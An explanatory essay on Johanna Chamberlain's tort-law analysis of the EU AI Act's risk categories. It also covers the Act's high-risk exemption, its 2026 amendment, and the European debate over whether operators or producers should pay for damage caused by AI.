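# Johanna Chamberlain's tort-law critique of the EU AI Act and the European debate on AI liability

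## What does Chamberlain argue about the AI Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It takes a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for AI systems in higher risk categories. The 2021 proposal had no rules on who must compensate people harmed by an AI system. That question belongs to tort law, which covers when a person must compensate another for harm outside any contract. European lawyers disagree about how much tort law has to change to deal with AI.

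Johanna Chamberlain, a Swedish tort lawyer, published *The Risk-Based Approach of the European Union's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation* in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, online in December 2022 and in print in 2023. The article compares how the proposal sorts risks with how tort law has long assessed them (Chamberlain, 2022). Its tone is mild, in keeping with the words "some comments" in its subtitle.

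Chamberlain defended a doctoral thesis on privacy and tort law in 2020 and then researched AI and the financial markets as a postdoc, according to Uppsala University's *Lectures with new associate professors at the Faculty of Law* (2024). She is now a senior lecturer in private law at Uppsala, and her latest book is about damages for PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals that pollute drinking water, according to the university's *PFAS contamination does not have to be time-barred* (2026).

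### How tort law handles risk

Fault-based liability requires the person who caused the harm to have acted wrongly, usually by negligence. Chamberlain, who takes most of her examples from Swedish law, describes a negligence test in two stages. The court first takes stock of four factors:

1. the risk of damage, meaning how likely it was;
2. the extent of the damage that could follow;
3. the alternatives open to the person who acted;
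4. that person's ability to realise all of this, in the sense of understanding it.

The court then weighs the first two factors, the likelihood and seriousness of the damage, against the last two, which it uses to decide whether the law can fairly expect the person to have acted differently. An easy alternative and a clear view of the danger still count towards negligence, just as a high likelihood of damage and serious damage do.

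Chamberlain gives the example of a ball kicked in a park and asks whether there was a risk that it would hit someone outside the game. Suppose an adult shoots hard towards a footpath on a busy Sunday. The ball is quite likely to hit someone, and though it may only break a pair of glasses, it could break a cyclist's wrist. The players could easily have turned their pitch around, and any adult can see the path. A court would probably find negligence. If the same kick hit a lone jogger who came out from behind a hedge at six in the morning, the court would probably treat it as an accident. If the player is five years old, the fourth factor, whether the player could recognise the risk, changes the answer again.

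Strict liability is liability without proof of fault, though the victim must still connect the loss to the activity. Legislators have traditionally imposed it on dangerous activities such as industry and transport, but also on military shooting exercises and on dog owners. Chamberlain writes in its favour that it spreads the cost of accidents, places responsibility on those with the most control and knowledge, and avoids hard questions of causation. The worry is that firms will stop supplying risky services that society needs. Chamberlain notes in a footnote that dog owners bear strict liability but cat owners do not, since dogs can do more damage and can be trained, and doubts "if control over cats is even possible".

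Assumption of risk limits the compensation of a person who agreed to take part in something dangerous. Someone who joins a football game accepts the usual knocks, but not an attack that goes beyond the game. Under Swedish law, a person can also consent to assault of the lower degree but not of the standard degree.

### The four risk levels

The 2021 proposal divided AI systems into four levels, which commentators call a "pyramid of criticality".

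| Level | Examples in the proposal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Subliminal manipulation; exploitation of children and other vulnerable groups; social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions | Prohibition |
| High risk | Safety components of machines, medical devices and toys; listed uses in education, employment, public services, border control and law enforcement | Permission subject to mandatory requirements, a conformity assessment before sale and supervision afterwards |
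| Limited risk | Systems that interact with people, detect emotions or generate deep fakes | Duty to inform people |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, computer games | No duties, only voluntary codes of conduct |

Most AI systems in use fell into the minimal-risk level, but most of the proposal's articles concerned the high-risk level. Chamberlain wonders why the pyramid includes the minimal level at all. She also counts chatbots as minimal-risk, which looks like a mistake, because chatbots interact with people and so came under the duty to inform them.

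### Can fixed categories be fair?

Chamberlain's central question is whether anyone can determine risk beforehand in fixed categories if the assessment is to be fair and duties are to be proportionate to risk. She sees two difficulties. First, a court looking for negligence considers every circumstance of the situation, while a category drawn up in advance leaves most of them out. Software that ranks job applicants, for instance, would be high-risk under the proposal whether a village bakery used it for one summer job or a multinational used it for ten thousand posts. Second, people perceive risk differently, so any single scale will seem too strict to some and too lax to others.

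The point about perception is the weaker of the two, since tort law has the same problem. Courts handle it by applying a largely objective standard of care, regardless of what the particular defendant or victim found alarming. But the Act's method does leave out individual circumstances, which is a real drawback.

Chamberlain nevertheless accepts the method. She concludes that "standardisation is necessary" because the risks of AI systems are largely unknown, so nobody can describe them all, even in an insurance contract. She tests the alternative by drafting a general rule under which anyone who causes harm by using an AI system without sufficient care must pay for it. Users would decide for themselves what sufficient care means. Some would experiment in harmful ways, and a court would examine what they did only after the damage, however large, had happened. That is acceptable when someone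 smashes a vase, but Chamberlain thinks AI calls for rules beforehand.

She adds that AI cases, unlike pure accidents, share a known element, the AI system. This argument is weaker than the one from timing, because road accidents share a known element too, and the term "AI system" covers things as different as a spam filter and a tool for border guards. The timing argument is persuasive, but it supports setting rules in advance alongside negligence, not instead of it. For example, speed limits bind drivers before any crash, and a court can still decide afterwards who drove carelessly.

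Chamberlain's case for categories could be stronger than she makes it. Tort law assesses negligence case by case, but strict liability applies to categories that a legislator has fixed beforehand. A dog owner, for example, cannot avoid liability by proving that the dog was placid. Chamberlain says that choosing which activities fall under strict liability involves weighing risks and costs, and she finds a similar weighing in the Act: at each level, the legislator weighed the systems' typical benefits, such as efficiency or faster public services, against their typical risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's approach therefore resembles strict liability, though it departs from negligence. Categories also let firms know before launch whether a system will face heavy duties or none, which no negligence test can do. Chamberlain calls the need for that clarity pressing.

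### The analogies with strict liability and assumption of risk

Chamberlain argues that high-risk AI systems resemble activities under strict liability because society wants both despite the danger and therefore allows them on conditions. But the conditions differ. A blasting company under strict liability pays for the damage it causes, however careful it was, whereas the provider of a high-risk AI system has to meet requirements before selling it, and the proposal did not oblige the provider to compensate victims. The analogy explains well why the EU would permit such systems with restrictions, but it does not by itself show that those who run them should be strictly liable. The European Parliament had recommended that step in 2020, and Chamberlain calls it "quite radical".

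Chamberlain is more tentative about assumption of risk. For limited-risk systems, the Act requires only that people be told they are talking to a machine or watching a generated video, and leaves them to decide whether to continue. Someone who continues after such a notice is a little like a footballer who accepts the risk of injury by playing. But Chamberlain points out that consent requires understanding, and many people do not know what a deep fake is or what difference it makes that they are talking to an AI. She does not mention that the notice on a deep fake goes to the viewer, while the person whose face appears in it may suffer greater harm and has not consented. She also asks whether the Act's prohibitions leave any room for people to accept risks, a question that recalls the limit Swedish law places on consent to assault. She sets the topic aside as peripheral for now.

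### Gaps at the top and the bottom of the pyramid

Chamberlain is concerned that the AI Act proposal prohibited only the practices it listed, so its prohibitions would not stop a harmful practice missing from the list. By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lists the conditions under which an organisation may process personal data and makes any other processing unlawful. Chamberlain concedes that EU law has used blacklists before, for example in its directive on unfair commercial practices. However, that directive also includes a general ban on unfair practices, while the AI Act proposal had no general clause to cover harmful practices missing from its list.

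Systems at the bottom of the risk pyramid have no duties under the Act and are not supervised. Chamberlain asks who can guarantee that nobody will ever use data from video games or spam filters to profile individuals. The GDPR would still apply in that example, since profiling involves personal data, but no authority would be checking the AI system itself. She also notes that companies often describe simple algorithms as AI, and wonders whether they will continue once the label brings obligations. To address the gaps, she argues that legislators must keep monitoring the categories and adapt them as the field develops.

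### Are prohibited AI systems riskier than dynamite?

The law commonly allows people to handle electricity, run railways and blast with dynamite under strict liability, but the proposal banned the practices at the top of the risk pyramid. Chamberlain concludes from this comparison that the EU considers the prohibited systems riskier than electricity, railways or dynamite.

That does not follow, because on Chamberlain's own account a prohibition results from weighing risks against benefits. A legislator may therefore ban something of modest risk because its benefits are even smaller. Dynamite kills people, but its usefulness in building tunnels can justify allowing it. The risks of social scoring can outweigh its benefits even if it never injures anyone physically.

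It is also unclear whether the EU was measuring the likelihood of harm. Chamberlain writes that prohibited systems contravene the Union's values, whereas high-risk systems "only" threaten them. This is a difference in kind, which accident statistics could not settle. Grozdanovski and De Cooman similarly find, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, that the Act's drafters relied mainly on the Union's values and consistency with existing EU law, and comparatively little on empirical knowledge. *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026) describes the Act's approach as part of a wider shift in EU digital policy from judging risk by scientific evidence towards judging it by constitutional values. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* notes that "risk" suggests a quantity, the probability of harm combined with its severity, but the Act applies the word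 to fundamental rights, where the assessment is qualitative.

The likelihood of harm and the usefulness of a practice did play some part in the prohibitions. The ban on exploiting vulnerable groups covered practices likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and the exceptions for live biometric identification make sense only if the drafters thought police use could sometimes be worth the intrusion. Still, conflict with EU values explains the list as a whole better than any ranking of dangers, and the comparison with dynamite applies one standard to two things that the law judges differently. Chamberlain is nonetheless right that the law of dangerous things used to be mostly about physical accidents and now also has to protect dignity and privacy, interests that legislators and citizens find harder to grasp.

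### Risk, uncertainty and trust

Chamberlain opens the article by remarking that risk "is not a legal concept", and then turns to tort law for help with it. She developed this point in a chapter with her Uppsala colleague Andreas Kotsios. The article already cites the chapter as forthcoming, so work on the two texts overlapped, but the chapter came out three years later in Bergström and Mitsilegas's collection *EU Law in the Digital Age* (2025).

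In *Defining Risk and Promoting Trust in AI Systems*, Chamberlain and Kotsios use the distinction between risk and uncertainty to criticise the EU's approach. The distinction goes back to 1921, when the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both insisted on it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Knightian uncertainty* that people face uncertainty when they can imagine the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Rolling dice involves risk because the probabilities are known, but with a technology that nobody has used before, we may only be able to list things that could go wrong.

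On this reading, the article's statement that the risks of AI are "largely unknown today" describes uncertainty. The label "high risk" then cannot be based on a measured probability. It reflects a decision to be careful with systems that affect jobs, borders or medical devices, however often they turn out to fail. This weakens the claim that the Act's duties are proportionate to risk, but it does not favour negligence, because the first factor in the negligence test is also a likelihood, and a judge faced with a new kind of AI accident would have to guess at it too. Strict liability is better suited to such cases because the court need not decide how probable the harm looked beforehand.

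Chamberlain is also more critical of the EU's emphasis on trust in the chapter than in the article. As she and Kotsios summarise the EU's reasoning, AI services will move freely in the internal market only if people trust them, trust requires control of the risks, and the law must supply that control. In the article, Chamberlain found the emphasis on trust well-grounded and cited a 2021 Swedish survey in which people were increasingly curious about AI but also apprehensive about their privacy. In the chapter, she and Kotsios argue that risk and trust can both be "rather problematic" as legal notions, and they end by discussing the problems of building regulatory goals and techniques around them.

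These doubts led Chamberlain to ask whether regulation based on rights, such as the GDPR, is giving way to regulation based on risks, such as the AI Act. In 2022, the Torsten Söderberg Foundation gave her 559,000 Swedish kronor to study the question. Grozdanovski and De Cooman think the Act both protects rights and regulates risks. Even if they are correct, the change matters to a tort lawyer. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation when someone misuses their data, while the AI Act proposal used people's rights to decide which systems needed supervision and left claims for damages to other laws.

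## Can AI risks be sorted in advance, and how has the article been cited?

Chamberlain wrote about the 2021 proposal, under which every system on the high-risk list faced the high-risk duties. The 2024 Act keeps the list but exempts a system if its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) shows that it poses no significant risk. This partly answers her doubt about fixed categories, though the exemption also relies on fixed categories.

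### How the Act defines risk

Article 3(2) of the final Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which are the first two factors in Chamberlain's negligence test. The definition omits the other two factors, which concern the person who acted, so it covers how dangerous a system is but not whether anyone was careless.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that "probability", "severity" and "combination" in the Act's definition of risk can each mean several things. Suppose that recruitment software wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 and handles 50,000 applications a year. The probability of harm is 0.01% per application, but the probability that the software wrongly rejects at least one applicant during the year is over 99%. A provider and a regulator could therefore honestly report very different risks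 from the same data.

Severity is hard to measure because no single unit works for harm to every right. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU, but money is a poor measure of damage to free expression or democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms instead of pricing them.

The most familiar way to combine the two is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adds up the results:

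Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. Suppose a police identification system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 100, while a music recommender has a 1-in-2 chance of causing a harm of severity 1. Their expected risks, P(E) × s(E), are 0.1 and 0.5, so the music recommender looks five times as risky. A regulator who puts severity first would set a severity threshold, say 50, and study probability only for systems above it, which would mean examining the police system and ignoring the recommender.

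Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts the severity of harm before its probability. It bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions, however likely harm is. On this view, legislators can sort AI systems before good accident statistics exist, provided they can agree which harms are grave.

### When is a listed system exempt?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system's intended purpose must meet at least one of four conditions:

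- (a) it performs a narrow procedural task;
- (b) it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- (c) it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- (d) it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning systems that automatically use personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work.

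The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left these rules in place. It added provisions to Article 6 on safety components and on products that need a third-party conformity assessment, but did not change the exemption. It also postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the exemption has not yet been tested in practice.

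### Software that sorts job applications

Annex III covers AI systems for recruitment, including those that analyse and filter job applications. Software that sorts applications is therefore high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it, which depends on what the sorting involves.

| What the software does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds duplicates and files each application under the right vacancy | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
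| Translates applications for a recruiter who reads them all | Exempt | Preparatory task |
| Checks past decisions for departures from the firm's usual pattern | Exempt if a person properly reviews the findings | Detection of patterns |
| Rejects applicants who lack a required licence | Doubtful | The check is narrow, but it ends the application |
| Scores applicants on how well they would do the job | High-risk | Profiling |

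The provider of the scoring tool could not avoid high-risk classification simply by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a system's purpose. It can only help show that the system performs a procedural or preparatory task, or improves finished work. The provider also could not split the tool into one module that extracts skills from CVs and another that matches them to the vacancy, and then claim an exemption for each. The Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influenced the decision.

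The European Commission published its draft of the guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for them. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to protective rules.

Article 6(3) responds to Chamberlain's objection only by sorting systems by function more finely than the proposal did. Software that ranks applicants is high-risk for both the village bakery with one summer job and the multinational with ten thousand posts, because none of the four conditions concerns the number of applicants, what they stand to lose or whether the employer had an easy alternative. On the Commission's reading, the words "significant risk" do not replace those conditions with a court-like assessment of all the circumstances, so the provider must still meet one of them to avoid the high-risk classification.

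A court's case-by-case assessment might not help a rejected applicant either. Li notes in *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* that an infringement of fundamental rights may not count as damage in tort law. The Act can address such a risk in advance even if the victim would later have no claim.

### Can providers understate the risk?

Providers decide for themselves whether Article 6(3) applies, and they save money if it does. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose the interpretation of risk that suits them. For example, a provider could estimate the probability of harm only from how often harm appears in its records. If it has recorded none, the estimate is zero, so the provider benefits from keeping few records. A Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior judgement of how likely the harm is, would stay above zero. Gasiola and colleagues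 recommend requiring estimates under more than one interpretation.

Chamberlain saw a similar conflict of interest when discussing the European Parliament's 2020 resolution on AI liability. She asked who would assess the risk, since the assessor's role might affect the result. She noted that notified bodies, the organisations that certify products, were supposed to prevent this. But no notified body takes part in the decision under Article 6(3).

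The objection is serious, though less so for recruitment software than it first appears. The four conditions concern what a system does, so a provider could not exempt a tool that scores applicants by estimating a low probability of harm. Providers have more discretion once a system is classified as high-risk, because they then have to estimate its risks and decide how far to reduce them.

Providers who claim the exemption must also document their assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but shortened the database entry. Providers must still state which condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their grounds. A rejected applicant or a journalist can therefore see that a provider claimed the exemption but not its reasoning, and depends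 on an authority to request the documentation. This makes understated risks harder to detect than under the 2024 text.

### Would it be better to classify systems one by one?

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, also supports risk-based regulation but regards important parts of the Act as departures from it. In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he criticises the Act for lacking case-by-case classification and a risk-benefit analysis. Chamberlain raised the same difficulty with categories but accepted them as necessary. Ebers believes the EU can correct the departures with tools the Act already contains.

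Ebers discloses that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported the 2024 paper, and says the views are his own. Technology companies would gain from a narrower high-risk category, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it. Chamberlain, who shares Ebers's doubt, declared no competing interests.

The complaint about benefits is only partly right, because Chamberlain finds, as do Gasiola and colleagues, that legislators weighed benefits against risks when they drew up the categories. For instance, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but permits them for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is much the same in both cases, so the exception depends on the system's purpose.

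Ebers's point is stronger for individual systems, because a provider cannot use Article 6(3) to argue that a system's benefits outweigh a significant risk. But it is not obvious that the Act should allow this argument. The provider would be weighing benefits, including its own profits, against risks to other people, and would have more opportunities for risk hacking. Case-by-case classification would be more attractive if a public authority weighed the benefits and risks, but firms would then have to wait for a decision on each system.

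### Negligence law inside the categories

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, use negligence law at a later stage. They take the high-risk category as given and ask how much providers of high-risk systems must do to reduce risk. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard.

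They support the argument with the history of medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on the same standard and ruled out economic considerations. The notified bodies' industry group reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to put the cost-benefit analysis in a separate document, so a rule that looked strict had encouraged firms to hide how they made their decisions.

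Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which required the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Reasonableness, the standard in negligence law, allows the burden of a precaution to be weighed against the risk it would remove. The final Act adopted the Parliament's requirement to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", but not the word "reasonably" in the test of acceptability.

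Fraser and Bello y Villarino's approach is more promising than choosing between fixed categories and individual assessment. Whether a provider has duties would depend on the system's category, but how much it must do would depend on what is reasonable for that system. A provider whose software ranks applicants for summer jobs could reasonably spend less on testing than one whose software fills ten thousand permanent posts. This approach would take into account some of the circumstances that Chamberlain found missing from the categories, and would do so before any damage happened, which her draft negligence rule could not do. Its weakness is that providers would mostly certify themselves against standards written by private bodies, with no judge involved. The two scholars therefore want detailed guidance from regulators and a say for the people whom the systems affect.

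The EU has since written something like a negligence test into one of its prohibitions. The 2024 Act had no specific ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, the kind of gap Chamberlain feared in a list of prohibited practices. After "nudification" apps spread, the EU used the 2026 amendment to ban such systems, along with those that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

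They cover systems built to produce such images. They also cover systems for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A court would also look at foreseeable harm and available precautions in a negligence case. A category fixed in advance can therefore take account of circumstances, although the EU needed two years to add this one.

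### Citations by and of the article

Chamberlain engages little with the specialist debate on AI liability in her 58 footnotes. Five of them (15, 16, 38, 43 and 55) cite pages 25 to 27 of the 2019 report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission had set up. She uses these pages for general points about strict liability, such as when it is suitable, how attitudes to it differ across the EU and why it often comes with compulsory insurance. She does not discuss the group's recommendations on AI.

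Chamberlain cites nothing by Gerhard Wagner, Gerald Spindler or Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, three law professors who have written on liability for AI. Her sources on tort theory include Cees van Dam's textbook on European tort law, Guido Calabresi's work on the cost of accidents and Thomas Wilhelmsson's study of strict liability in the Nordic countries. Any disagreement between her and the three professors therefore has to be inferred by comparing their positions.

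Gasiola and colleagues cite Chamberlain's article twice in their August 2026 paper, both times about the minimal-risk level. They take from it that this level is a residual category, containing every system that the Act does not place higher, and that minimal-risk systems offer potential benefits. They use the point about benefits to explain why the Act treats any remaining risks as acceptable. Chamberlain, however, warned straight after mentioning the benefits that risks might still exist at this level or emerge later. Gasiola and colleagues discuss at length how to combine the probability and severity of harm, but they do not use her comparison with tort law.

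## Who should pay when AI causes damage?

Chamberlain devotes much of her article to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution that asked the Commission to propose a regulation on compensation and included a full draft. Parliament adopted it on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Under the draft, the operator, meaning the person or company that controls the risk of an AI system in use, pays for the damage. The Commission did not adopt this approach, and its two 2022 proposals focused on producers. Tort lawyers disagree about whether operators or producers should pay, and about whether they should pay only when something was wrong with the system.

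### Parliament's 2020 resolution

The draft has one set of rules for high-risk systems on a list and another for every other AI system.

| | High-risk systems on the list | All other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability | Presumed fault |
| Operator's main defences | Force majeure | Proof of due care; force majeure |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm | Left to national law |
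| Time limit for injury claims | 30 years | Left to national law |

Operators of ordinary systems can prove due care by showing that they chose a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed every available update. An operator cannot escape liability under either set of rules by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

The maximum amounts cover everyone hurt in the same incident. If a high-risk system injures four people who each lose €1 million, they share €2 million and recover half their losses. The draft preserves claims under contract and product liability law, among others, but does not mention ordinary negligence. A badly injured person might therefore win more easily under strict liability but receive less than under ordinary negligence.

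Parliament defined high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm at random, beyond what people can reasonably expect. The Commission would keep a list of high-risk systems and review it at least every six months with help from a standing committee. The rapporteur, Axel Voss (*Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020), had listed high-risk systems in an annex to his draft report, but Parliament left the annex blank in the text it adopted. Parliament also wanted strict liability for systems the Commission had not yet assessed if they repeatedly caused serious harm, but the draft articles contain no such rule.

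An AI system can have more than one operator. A frontend operator benefits from using the system and has some control over the risk. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. If a shop delivers parcels by drone and another company runs the navigation software, a passer-by injured by the drone could claim full compensation from either. The two companies would then divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk.

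### Chamberlain's reading of the resolution

Chamberlain calls strict liability for high-risk AI systems "quite radical" because Parliament would be deciding in advance that all of them resemble the dangerous activities already subject to it, such as the use of dynamite. She finds the broader idea of different liability rules for different risks in line with tort law. Her concern is how many AI systems Parliament would treat as that dangerous.

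That concern depends on "high-risk" meaning the same thing in the resolution and the AI Act. Chamberlain writes that Parliament wanted the list of high-risk systems in an annex to the AI regulation, but Parliament meant an annex to its own liability regulation. The Commission proposed the AI Act only six months later. Parliament had in mind systems that endanger strangers, and gave the example of people in a public square, most of whom nobody could identify in advance. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act but fits this description badly, because the employer knows who has applied. Strict liability might therefore have covered far fewer systems than Chamberlain feared.

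She also wrongly concludes that only minimal-risk systems would stay under traditional negligence, where the victim has to prove fault. Parliament applied presumed fault to every AI system missing from its list, however harmless. Suppose an AI thermostat in a storage company's warehouse fails and the heat ruins a customer's paintings. On Chamberlain's reading, the customer would have to prove that the company was careless, but the draft requires the company to prove that it took care. This matters because most AI systems are minimal-risk. She probably read the Act's four risk levels into Parliament's resolution, which has only two.

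Chamberlain is more perceptive about immaterial harm, such as an invasion of privacy or an insult to dignity. She expects it could become the most common kind of harm from AI and thinks there may well be a case for rules on compensating it, as in the GDPR. Parliament included significant immaterial harm only if it led to a verifiable economic loss. If a face recognition system wrongly identified a shopper as a thief and guards searched her in front of her neighbours, she would receive nothing for the humiliation unless it cost her money. Chamberlain quotes this condition but does not discuss how many victims it would exclude.

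### The Expert Group's test of physical danger

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, appeared eleven months before the resolution. Gerald Spindler was one of the sixteen members who wrote it. Gerhard Wagner and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti are not on the list of members, though the list covers only one of the group's two formations.

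The experts also support strict liability for operators where a new technology can typically cause significant harm, comparable to the dangers already under strict liability. They do not consider novelty alone a sufficient reason. For now, strict liability would mainly cover machines of a certain weight and speed that move around in public places, such as vehicles, drones and delivery or cleaning robots. It would normally exclude smart home appliances. It might also exclude surgical and factory robots, because few people come near them and those who do usually have other protection, such as a contract with the hospital or a workers' compensation scheme.

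This test largely avoids what Chamberlain finds radical, which is treating a whole regulatory category as hazardous. It depends on whether a particular machine is dangerous in the way that cars are.

When there are two operators, the experts would place strict liability on the one with more control over the risk. This is fairer to a company with little influence than Parliament's solution, but harder on victims, who may not know how control is divided. The experts recognize this, so they want legislators to name the liable operator in advance where possible. For highly automated cars, that could be the provider that runs the system and registers the car. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its Legal Affairs Committee, likewise recommends a single responsible operator for high-risk systems.

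The experts also think a company should not escape liability by using a machine to do an employee's work. In many legal systems, an employer must pay when an employee misbehaves and harms someone, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In the experts' view, a hospital should likewise be liable if its surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made. Once robots are better than surgeons at avoiding harm, they should be compared with other robots on the market. The experts discussed this standard at length but reached no final conclusion.

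Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) criticise the report for covering too many different technologies. The experts deal with AI, connected household devices and distributed ledgers (shared digital records such as blockchains) together, although a hacked kettle and an out-of-control drone raise quite different problems. The objection is fair for the recommendations on proof, which apply to all these technologies, but weaker for operator liability, where weight, speed and place considerably limit which technologies are covered.

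A 2020 study for the European Parliament objects that the experts rely too much on member states' laws, which leads to fragmentation. This objection is harder to answer because the experts believe most countries could largely carry out their advice on operators by extending existing strict liability rules, which differ widely.

### Should the producer or the operator pay?

In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, Wagner (2022) makes the most forceful case for holding producers liable. He argues that autonomy moves control from the user to the manufacturer. The driver of a conventional car chooses its speed and direction, but someone in a fully autonomous car has no more influence than a bus passenger. The manufacturer designed the system's behaviour and can improve it through updates, so liability should give the manufacturer a reason to do so. Wagner writes that making operators strictly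 liable for harm they cannot prevent "does not make sense at all", but he would keep them liable for their own carelessness and under existing strict liability rules, such as those for cars.

Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, also raised technical objections to Parliament's draft. He argued that the concept of a backend operator created needless friction with product liability, since this operator may also be the manufacturer. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, similarly found the responsibility of manufacturers unsettled. Wagner also objected that fault-based liability for ordinary systems would force some countries to give up rules more generous to victims. His worry was reasonable, because the draft's recitals (its introductory explanations) leave room for stricter national laws, but its articles contain no clear exception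 to match.

The bus comparison works well for a private person in a driverless car, but it is less convincing for a business that runs a fleet of machines, because the business decides where and when they operate. The Expert Group made the same point about owners and users in general, and added that they benefit directly from the technology. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in their law and economics analysis *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, expect AI systems to remain less than fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, so they think the people involved still need incentives to prevent harm. They would match a frontend operator's liability to its degree of control, which they think lawmakers can determine only sector by sector.

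Liability rules can affect how much an operator uses a machine, as well as how carefully. Suppose that running a cleaning robot during rush hour saves a station €6 an hour but causes injuries costing an average of €8 an hour, even when everyone takes care. If the station is liable only for carelessness, it will keep running the robot, because travellers bear the €8. Under strict liability, the station would pay for the injuries, so it would lose €2 an hour and do better to clean at night.

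Wagner answers that manufacturers can charge according to use, as motor insurers already do. A manufacturer that expected to pay the €8 could add it to the hourly price. But Wagner wants manufacturers to pay only when a product is defective, so the manufacturer of a robot with no defect would owe nothing and have no €8 to pass on. His argument against operator liability would be much stronger if manufacturers had to pay for all the accidents their systems cause, a rule he rejects for now.

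He is also sceptical about special rules for AI. Negligence applies to horse-drawn coaches and software alike, and he prefers to update product liability for all products. Parliament wanted a separate regulation for AI operators, while the Expert Group mostly wanted to adapt existing law. Chamberlain takes a position between the two, accepting AI-specific safety rules but urging lawyers to use familiar tort law as fully as they can for liability.

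### Does there have to be a defect?

Product liability already requires no proof of fault, but the victim must normally show that the product was defective. Wagner judges defects by comparing costs and benefits. Suppose a better sensor would add €400 to the cost of a robot and prevent injuries costing €1,000 over its working life. A robot without the sensor would then be defective. If the sensor cost €3,000, a robot without it would not be defective unless the robot's remaining risks and production costs together outweighed its usefulness.

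EU law defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, which sounds like a different test. Wagner replies that most people expect products to be safe and have never considered what each degree of safety would cost, so a survey of their expectations would settle nothing. His argument is persuasive, but his test demands a lot of victims. Someone hurt by a robot would need to identify a better design and estimate its costs and benefits, even though the manufacturer has most of the information. The Expert Group would make the producer prove that there was no defect if proving a defect was disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim.

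Spindler went further in a 2019 chapter on liability for robots. Li and colleagues report that he suggested making developers strictly liable even if their system had no defect. Victims would then only have to prove that the system caused their injury. Wagner considers this too "radical" for current technology, though worth exploring for a future in which AI systems dominate. He doubts that AI will cause more harm than machines under human control, and sees no good reason to treat a victim of AI better than the victim of an ordinary machine. The second argument is stronger, because the first is a 2022 forecast that accident records could prove wrong.

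Borghetti was one of seven scholars who wrote the European Law Institute's response to the Commission's consultation on AI liability. According to Li and colleagues, the response repeated the Expert Group's view that producers' strict liability for defects should play a key role. Because the response was joint, Borghetti might argue for more on his own. Still, the response places him nearer to Wagner than to Parliament on the importance of producers, though the Expert Group also supported strict liability for some operators, which Wagner opposes.

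### Can anyone insure an unknown risk?

Strict liability is of little use to a victim if the liable company has no money, so Chamberlain welcomes compulsory insurance. She describes it as a requirement for operators of AI systems in general, but Parliament limited it to high-risk systems. She argues that insurers can cover largely unknown risks because imagining what might happen is their ordinary business.

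The Expert Group is less confident about compulsory insurance, because requiring insurance that no insurer will sell amounts to banning the technology. It would make insurance compulsory only after careful analysis, and mainly where harm is likely to be frequent or severe and operators could not pay for it themselves. For example, a national railway could probably compensate an injured traveller from its own funds, but a small cleaning contractor might go bankrupt.

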